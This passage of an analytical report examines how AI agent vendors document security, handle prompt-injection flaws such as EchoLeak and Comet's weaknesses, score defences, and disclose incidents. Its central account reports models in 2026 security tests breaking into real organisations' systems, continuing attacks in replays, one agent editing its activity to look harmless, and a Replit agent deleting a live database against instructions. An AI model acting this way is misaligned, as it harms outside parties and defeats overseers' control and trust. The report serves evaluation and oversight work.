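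The 56% figure needs two qualifications. A filled field may contain very little, since the average entry is 14 words long and the one for Claude Code's bug bounty is just "Yes". Some blanks may also be harmless. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and the researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for only eight agents, so up to 22 blanks in that field could mean that none were known. Without that field, at least 54% of the remaining fields are still empty.

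### Who is responsible for Comet and Breeze

Among the indexed companies, only the large US AI developers and the Chinese companies ran their own models. Most of the rest built on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the safety of their agents depends on decisions at two or more companies, and the model's system card covers only some of those decisions.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can act on pages for the user. Once the assistant starts a task, the user can't easily step in until it finishes. A model developer can train its model to distrust instructions on web pages, but Perplexity designs the browser around the model, and third parties write the pages.

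According to Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, the Comet browser's main weakness is that it has no instruction hierarchy to separate the user's commands from text on a page. A buyer couldn't learn this from the underlying model's system card, because the weakness is in the product. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet itself.

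HubSpot's Breeze divides responsibility further, among OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer. HubSpot adds PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, to the OpenAI model. Actions need the customer's approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval. The researchers also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent.

A stranger could attack a HubSpot Breeze agent by typing a hidden instruction into a company's contact form, if the new record starts the agent. Whether the attack works depends on the model's training, HubSpot's protections and the company's approval settings, but HubSpot publishes no result for the three together. Breeze works mainly with internal databases and the company's own tools, which limits the damage outside the company.

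HubSpot's compliance claims, which cover SOC 2 and the privacy laws GDPR and HIPAA, don't answer the question either.

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, rated 100 agents and found a correlation near zero between a vendor's certificates and four of the five kinds of defence they scored. They excluded the fifth, monitoring, because their rules require a certificate for the top monitoring score. Rough scores tend to weaken correlations, so the result doesn't prove that certificates and defences are unrelated, but it gives buyers no reason to treat one as evidence of the other.

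A certificate that requires attack tests could be more informative. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the scoring method, lists one, AIUC-1, that involves quarterly adversarial testing.

### Where outsiders can report a flaw

Someone who finds a way to hijack an agent needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. For each vendor, they checked the standard file where websites list security contacts, the main bug bounty platforms and web search results.

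Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% pay for valid reports, 16% accept them without payment, and 21 vendors offer only a contact address. Companies that develop models did much better than the rest. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. The researchers may have missed some channels, but a person trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

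In the Index, which covers a different set of products, 18 of the 30 agents (60%) have a bug bounty or disclosure programme, which is similar to the figure of about 56% for vendors in this study.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors mention AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and some of those 48 exclude them. The table shows how often the policies include or exclude five kinds of problem.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
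|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports most readily when an attack causes what they already recognise as a security breach, whatever the technique. They are less willing to accept reports of flaws in what the model says. Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that problems with a model's behaviour can't be fixed directly the way ordinary bugs can. Other vendors cite a lack of demonstrable harm or say the behaviour is expected.

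Google's argument makes sense for a chatbot that insults the person who provoked it, but it is weaker for an agent that can act on other people's accounts and data. The four exclusions of prompt injection are more worrying for buyers, because the victim of a hijacking has usually done nothing wrong.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted 115 vendors with such policies, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. But an outsider can't know beforehand whether such a vendor will welcome or reward a report of an AI flaw.

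If an injection works against an agent built on another company's model, the fault may lie with the product, the model or both, and the person who finds it may not know which model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass relevant reports on to the model's developer or name the AI services they use and say where to report flaws in them. This would be an easy improvement for companies like HubSpot that already know whose model they are using.

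### How the AI Risk Quadrant scores agents

Neelou and colleagues' AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), published in June 2026, rates 100 agents in ten classes. Its best-known result is that 83% of claimed defences are "not publicly verifiable".

Adversa AI describes three scores. Attack surface (A) runs from 1 to 10 and measures how easily someone can compromise the agent. Blast radius (B), also from 1 to 10, measures how much damage a compromised agent could do. Defence controls (D) run from 0 to 15, with up to three points each for filtering inputs, isolating the agent, restricting its actions, filtering outputs and monitoring. A formula combines the three:

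AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

When D is 7, the score equals B. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

The scores describe each agent's default settings, so optional protections don't count. They also depend on the evidence for each control. A control can earn three points if outsiders can check it, for example through published research or open code, but at most two if the only evidence is the vendor's documentation. It earns at most one if the raters have to infer it from the agent's design, and zero if there is no evidence.

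The 83% figure is the share of awarded points without publicly verifiable evidence. These points still have some basis in vendor documentation or the agent's design, so the figure doesn't mean that 83% of defences are missing or ineffective. Adversa AI's announcement, *AIRQ* (2026), goes further and states that 83% of vendors' security claims "cannot be independently verified". The raters didn't establish this, because they never tried to test the defences. A customer with a trial account might be able to check many of them.

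The combined score, where higher is supposed to be better, is harder to defend. Comet scores 4.11, based on an attack surface of 7.24, a blast radius of 5.5 and defence controls of 4. If Perplexity restricted the browser so that its blast radius fell to 2 and nothing else changed, the score would drop to 1.49. This would move Comet from medium to critical risk on Adversa AI's recommended bands, even though a hijacked Comet could do much less harm.

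The formula deliberately penalises agents that can do little, because it measures how much capability an organisation can safely adopt. That may be useful to know, but "critical risk" is a misleading name for it. Neelou and colleagues themselves advise buyers to value a small blast radius. A buyer would do better to look at the three separate scores.

Some of the other findings follow largely from the scoring rules. For example, the report says that an agent's ability to run tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but blast radius is calculated from such abilities, and the ability to run code makes up 20% of it. The report also says that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. The report didn't test the agents with attacks, so this is a difference in scores, and buyers can't infer from it that 2.6 times fewer attacks would succeed.

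The report and its method also differ on which defences are easiest to check. Neelou and colleagues list isolation among the hardest to verify, while Adversa AI has high confidence in the isolation scores because of published research and what raters can see in the design.

AI models collect the evidence, calculate the scores and review them. People check the results the system flags and approve the final list. Adversa AI acknowledges that a second run could give slightly different scores and that the weights reflect editorial judgement. To its credit, it publishes the rules in enough detail for outsiders to find problems like the one with blast radius.

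Adversa AI, which leads the project, sells attack testing and runtime protection for agents. It therefore benefits when buyers worry about unverified defences and follow the report's advice to ask vendors for test results. Contributors include people from NIST and the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* attributes the report to "independent researchers" without naming Adversa AI. The team may well be independent of the vendors it rates, but readers should know about its lead company's commercial interest.

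### Unpublished tests and well-documented agents

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. The distinction matters for Comet, Perplexity's browser. On 20 February 2026, the day of the Cambridge press release, Trail of Bits disclosed in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) that Perplexity had hired it to attack the browser before launch. The testers demonstrated four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

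The Index covers information up to 31 December 2025, so the researchers were right that they could find no outside test of Comet. Comet had been tested, but the findings were still secret. The public could already use Comet by the end of 2025, and for at least seven weeks they did not have access to these findings.

An agent can have a full set of safety documents and still be unsafe. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent had information in one each. Yet most attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's later coding test, which used a stronger attacker. Anthropic's openness lets buyers see this weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in PromptArmor's ranking, although Google published no comparable figure.

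The AIRQ score can rise when a vendor publishes more but changes nothing else. If one of Comet's defences deserved three points but received two because only Perplexity's own documentation supported it, publishing proof would raise the browser's score from 4.11 to 4.57. This is a reasonable reward for openness, but the browser would be no harder to attack.

Both ratings are also becoming dated. The AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and no newer edition seems to have appeared since. The AIRQ site still had its June edition in late November, though Neelou and colleagues recommend reassessing agents every quarter. Neither edition covers OpenAI's dots, which launched in September with published attack results for the finished agent, so the Index's count of four system cards no longer covers the whole market.

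## Incidents and vulnerability reports

Surveys show what vendors have published about their testing, but some failures become known only when something goes wrong or an outsider finds a flaw. Incident and vulnerability reports can reveal problems that no tester had thought to look for, but they don't give a failure rate. The number of reports depends heavily on who searches and what they count as one incident.

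### Anthropic's search of its own records

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In such a test, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. These agents could reach the real internet and attacked targets outside the simulation.

OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

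The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs involved a break-in, but Anthropic counted them as three incidents because four affected the same company. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. A developer that never searched its records could have had as many incidents and honestly reported that it knew of none.

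Anthropic's first search was incomplete because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

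Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic doesn't say how many milder cases it found, if any.

The wider search is reassuring, partly because it recovered every known incident, though finding a known incident is easier than finding an unknown one. But the search relied on Claude as the reviewer, and Anthropic reports in the same post that a different monitor would have missed one of the four incidents. That monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

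One search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and the other found seven in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had mostly added transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had behaved better. A more useful rate would be the share of security tests with working internet access in which the model attacked a real system, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tests had such access.

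### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it thought Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It attributes the mistake partly to wanting to publish quickly.

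The July account also described it as somewhat reassuring that an internal research model, the newest of the three models involved, stopped once it identified its target as real. For the September assessment, Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the original transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Because an incident report records only one outcome, it doesn't establish that a model that stopped would do so again.

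The incidents led to better tests. Anthropic had not seen behaviour this severe in its pre-release checks, because it had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These are measured rates, but they apply to a situation that Anthropic chose because a model had already failed in it.

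Anthropic also tested its July claim that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. It found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all of the first three incidents, but auto mode would have blocked only two.

### One incident, ten runs or nineteen actions

AISI, the UK institute, had an incident of its own in late July. Unlike Anthropic, it had given the agents internet access on purpose, to see what they could do under realistic conditions. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It published its findings a week later.

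AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
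| Incidents, as the AI Incident Database files them | 1 |
| Unauthorised actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one such action, all seven models | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Mythos 5 runs | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 |

Press accounts mostly repeated AISI's headline figure of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), which covers Anthropic's later analysis, instead gives 9 of 43 runs (21%). Both are correct, because the second figure covers only Mythos 5 and the tenth run involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% averages over seven models, five of which took no such actions, so the 21% describes Mythos 5 much better.

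The count of 19 actions is the least useful figure for comparisons. AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The 16% obtained by dividing 19 by 122 is not a meaningful rate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists the whole episode as a single entry.

The 21% is also uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%. The interval assumes that the runs were independent, but some agents reused material that earlier agents had left online. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved a credential that another lab's agent had left in public, so Sol's count depended partly on another model's behaviour.

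A mistake in the instructions probably raised the rate too. In a number of runs it led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI notes that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic later replayed the worst run from a point before the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% doesn't conflict with the 21% because every replay started partway through the worst run.

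In the replays, warnings also worked better before an attack than during one. According to Infobae, the 83% fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to say that real people could be harmed. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 gave it up in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. A company running an agent should have a way to stop it from outside, because telling it about the harm may come too late.

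Readers also need to check which incidents an assessment covers. Anthropic wrote in September that Claude had not tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in any of its four incidents. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and one left public messages offering to collaborate with others. Anthropic states that its assessment excludes AISI's incident, but a reader who missed that sentence would get too favourable a picture of Mythos 5.

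### How Meta and Google disclosed theirs

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred. Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google also happened in Irregular's test environments. In a statement carried by TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Irregular says it notified all relevant AI labs in late July.

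| Developer | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not given | Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | July | Apparently Irregular | Apparently late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular | Late July | 18 September |

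Meta commented quickly but gave little detail at first. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and confirmed that a Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. It isn't clear whether Meta came forward on its own. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the story on Thursday 6 August, but US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to the day before. In her letter to Meta, she questions whether the company's containment and real-time monitoring were adequate.

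Kumari reports more details from Meta, including that the model altered a real website's database. Meta promised to have someone independent verify that test environments are isolated, and to keep real companies out of its scenarios. These measures address the causes Meta identified, but outsiders would need a transcript to judge how the model behaved.

Google took about seven weeks and gave less detail. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google made the incidents public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It had told the three affected companies and the US authorities, but declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini involved.

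Google said it did not disclose the events earlier because the model did no damage and stopped when it detected the mistake. Google also compared the events to a bug bounty programme. The comparison is poor because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not.

Google's claim that its model stopped in all three cases deserves some weight, but Anthropic's reruns show that one good outcome proves little. By the method used earlier for zero results, three stops out of three are compatible with a model that would carry on as much as 63% of the time. Google could narrow this range by replaying the transcripts, as Anthropic did.

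Anthropic's disclosures were the most detailed of the group. The company named the released models, gave the number of runs, published one transcript and corrected its own account. It also reported the most incidents, so ranking developers by reported incidents would penalise Anthropic for looking for them.

Adding up the disclosures doesn't give a reliable total either. Anthropic reported four incidents in Irregular's tests, OpenAI one, Meta one and Google three break-ins, which makes nine. Counting runs gives at least 12, and counting causes might give only one, a testing company's failure to isolate its environments. Some disclosures may also involve the same victim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real organisation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes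 that OpenAI's case closely resembles one of Anthropic's. None of the developers named the organisations, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

The dates can also mislead, because the disclosures came in a burst between July and September but the events go back to January. Much of the burst followed from the Hugging Face case, which prompted Anthropic to search and Irregular to alert its other customers.

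News-based databases may also duplicate incidents and describe them inconsistently. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, appears to list Meta's incident twice. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's system, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. Both entries have AI-generated summaries. The AI Incident Database lists the event once, under *Muse Spark 1.1*.

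### EchoLeak and its identifier

The break-ins happened in tests with weakened safeguards, but vulnerability reports can concern agents that customers already use. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose company data, went through the usual process for a serious software flaw.

Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June with an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

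The delay protected customers by not alerting attackers to an open flaw, but it also meant that a company choosing an assistant that spring could not have known about it.

EchoLeak is better evidence of a weakness than of harm, although it is sometimes described as a real-world attack. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) record it as "demonstrated" because they found no documented harm to a customer. An attack could still have gone unnoticed. EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on the malicious email, but the attack took effect only when the victim asked Copilot something.

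An identifier makes a flaw easier to track because readers can tell when two security companies are describing the same flaw under different names. Many prompt injection flaws never get an identifier.

Vendors often decide whether flaws in their own products receive CVE numbers, because the CVE programme authorises organisations, including many large software companies, to assign them. A vendor that regards prompt injection as expected model behaviour may not accept a report of it as a vulnerability, and some disclosure policies exclude it.

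Where an agent is hosted can also affect whether its flaws get public identifiers. Identifiers became useful largely because customers could use them to find out which software to update. When a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, it can fix a flaw without customers doing anything, so it may see little reason to publish an identifier. In 2024, Microsoft began issuing identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. EchoLeak got its identifier under this practice, but another vendor might have left no public record of the same flaw.

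Injection also fits the CVE format badly. A CVE entry normally describes a particular defect in a particular product, which the vendor can fix. Microsoft could close the specific route by which EchoLeak exposed data. But if 3.70% of attacks succeed against a model in a browser test, there may be no single defect to list. Customers would learn little from a separate entry for each successful wording, or from one entry for the model's general weakness that stayed open indefinitely.

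The number of vulnerability identifiers depends on a vendor's publishing policy as well as the quality of its products. An agent with no identifiers may be secure, or its vendor may fix flaws without disclosing them.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues tried to bring these scattered reports together in a registry of 487 records of events and vulnerabilities disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The registry closed four days before Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident.

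They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability notices, vendors' posts, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, shared sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match, and merging duplicates removed 115 candidates. Every record has a supporting quotation from a source, but the quotation shows only that the source made the claim.

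Several reports of one event count as one record, as does a campaign with many malicious files, however many people it affects. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it count as two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of real harm. A flaw without a CVE number can still be included.

Rules like these make the count consistent, but they don't settle every case. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), for example, describes three flaws in Google's Gemini assistant, since fixed, under one name. A cataloguer could reasonably count it as one disclosure or three vulnerabilities.

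The registry records how an event became public separately from whether it harmed anyone, which is its most useful feature. A demonstration on a live product counts as harm only if a real party suffered a consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
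| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

More than half of the 487 records are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, and these account for only five of the 184 cases of harm. Calling all the records "AI agent incidents" would greatly exaggerate the known damage.

The failures without an attacker are especially relevant to vendors' figures because injection tests cannot detect them. In one, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions not to change anything. Some records concern physical machines such as autonomous vehicles, so Kumar and colleagues also analyse 336 cases in which a generative AI agent itself acted. Of the 81 cases with real harm, 34 (42%) involved no attacker.

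### Why the registry cannot give a failure rate

Of those 336 records, 24% involved real harm. This is a share of collected reports and depends on who publishes them, so it does not measure how often agents cause harm or what share of agent failures do. One security researcher's website supplied 75 records, none of which involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without that website and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

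Comparisons within the registry have the same weakness. Real harm appears in 8% of records on agents that need approval for important actions and in 54% of records on fully autonomous ones. These figures don't establish that autonomy increases the danger, though it may well do so. The records on approval-based agents are almost all vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent's autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for record type, the shares became 41% and 45%, though they consider some groups too small for firm conclusions.

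To get a failure rate, one would need to know how many tasks agents carried out and what share of their failures became public:

failure rate = recorded failures ÷ (share of failures recorded × number of tasks)

The number of tasks agents have carried out and the share of harmful failures that reach the registry are both unknown. If agents had carried out a billion tasks and one in 100 harmful failures had been recorded, the 81 records would imply about one harmful failure per 123,000 tasks. With 100 billion tasks and one in ten failures recorded, the rate would be about one per 123 million. These inputs are invented, but nothing in the registry makes one pair more plausible than the other.

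A growing number of records also does not show that agents are becoming more dangerous. If use grew tenfold and reported failures doubled, the failure rate per task would fall by 80%, assuming that people reported the same share of failures. The count could also rise while agents became safer if vendors started searching their records more carefully.

Kumar and colleagues state these limits clearly and warn against using the registry to rank vendors. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. One person made or settled the original labels. A second person checked them all but could see the first person's decisions, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

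Vendors could supply part of the missing information, because they can count the tasks their hosted agents perform. Anthropic's rate for Opus 5 in internal use has limits, but it is closer to a real failure rate than anything in the registry.

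## Reporting duties in law and in voluntary commitments

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York all require reports of certain incidents, but most agent hijackings would do too little damage to qualify. None of these laws requires an agent vendor to publish an attack success rate.

| Instrument | Who has duties | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
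| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Any company that provides such a system, whoever trained the model | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure failures | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The model's developer | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
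| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | 29 September 2026 | None | None |

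### When an agent is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this year's changes left that rule in place.

The Act regulates models and finished systems separately. Most duties for a finished system fall on its provider, the company that puts it on the market. HubSpot is therefore the provider of its Breeze agents, although OpenAI trained the underlying model. No other instrument in the table covers vendors that only build on another company's model. But the Act's main duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones.

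A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. General-purpose agents are hard to classify because they have no single intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the same documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

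A customer can also make an agent high-risk. If a company adapts a general office agent to screen job applicants, for example, it legally becomes the provider, and the original vendor must give it technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The vendor does not have this duty if it clearly specified that the system should not be adapted for high-risk uses. The customer could then be fully responsible for the agent while having little of the information it needs.

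None of this helps buyers yet, because in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

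### Whether Article 15 suits agents

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and to perform consistently. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. An email that makes an agent forward private messages fits that description well.

The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the expected levels of robustness and cybersecurity, with relevant metrics and any known conditions that could affect those levels. Attack success rate would be an obvious metric to include, but the Act doesn't specify it. The instructions go to the customer, not to the public.

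Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15 suits systems with easily specified tasks, such as image recognition, but fits agents badly. Accuracy can only be measured where there is a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so nobody can mark a single decision as correct. The consistency requirement doesn't solve this, because assessors usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

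Robustness is a better fit, since it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. But the Act treats it mainly as resilience to technical faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. An agent can fail even when every component works, for example by pursuing its goal in a way the user never intended.

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar objection to Article 15's list of attacks, which includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Each listed attack involves tampering at a particular point, but a hijacked AI financial adviser could steer its user gradually, through messages that each look harmless.

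The argument is more convincing for open-ended work than for prompt injection. In most injection tests, a program can check whether the attack worked, so the lack of a right answer isn't a problem. Vendors can also measure consistency by running the same task many times, at least for tasks with a checkable result.

For prompt injection, the greater weakness is that Article 15 sets no method for measuring attack success rates and no limit on them. A provider could report its rate per attempt or per scenario and call the level appropriate. In Gray Swan's competition, those rates were 0.5% and 35% for Claude Opus 4.5.

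Article 9 fills part of the gap by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate information. The customer, who often decides which tools an agent can use and when it must ask for approval, has much lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs.

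### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days, but the deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption.

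If an agent forwarded a month of private messages to a stranger, the provider would probably have to report it only if it counted as a breach of fundamental rights. The duty is unlikely to have much effect before December 2027, because it also depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules.

Data protection law is more likely to apply to such a leak today. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation usually gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. That organisation will often be the customer that used the agent, so the regulator may hear of the failure from the customer rather than the vendor.

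### Duties on the most capable models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" already apply. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model has none of these duties.

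The adversarial tests have to address systemic risks, meaning those with large effects across the EU. A developer could therefore comply without measuring how often a planted email hijacks its agent. The voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognised way to comply, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hijacking is not one of the four, though it could lead to several of them.

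The code's testing requirements go further than most of the published tests. Signatories must evaluate a model together with the tools and software that turn it into an agent, and independent outside evaluators have a role. Signatories send the results to the AI Office but publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so buyers may never see the most informative results.

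Gardhouse and colleagues consider these rules the Act's most significant response to failures by agents. They also point out that periodic outside evaluations can miss misuse that develops over a long period.

Model developers also have to give companies that build on their models a good understanding of what the models can and can't do. HubSpot could learn about weaknesses in OpenAI's models this way, but a developer might offer only general caveats, and the Act gives HubSpot few means of demanding more.

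The Omnibus helps with one problem, which is that separate authorities supervise the model and the agent. Under the amended Article 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. It can therefore examine both the model and the agent in a product like Claude Code. Supervision of Breeze would generally remain split between the AI Office, for OpenAI's model, and national authorities, for HubSpot's product.

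### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that they also use the same thresholds. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" has annual revenue above $500 million.

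The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report with every new frontier model. The report contains mostly basic information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card, so Anthropic and OpenAI may not need a new kind of document.

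A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A developer would have to include results from prompt injection tests only if it had assessed hijacking as a way to cause harm on that scale.

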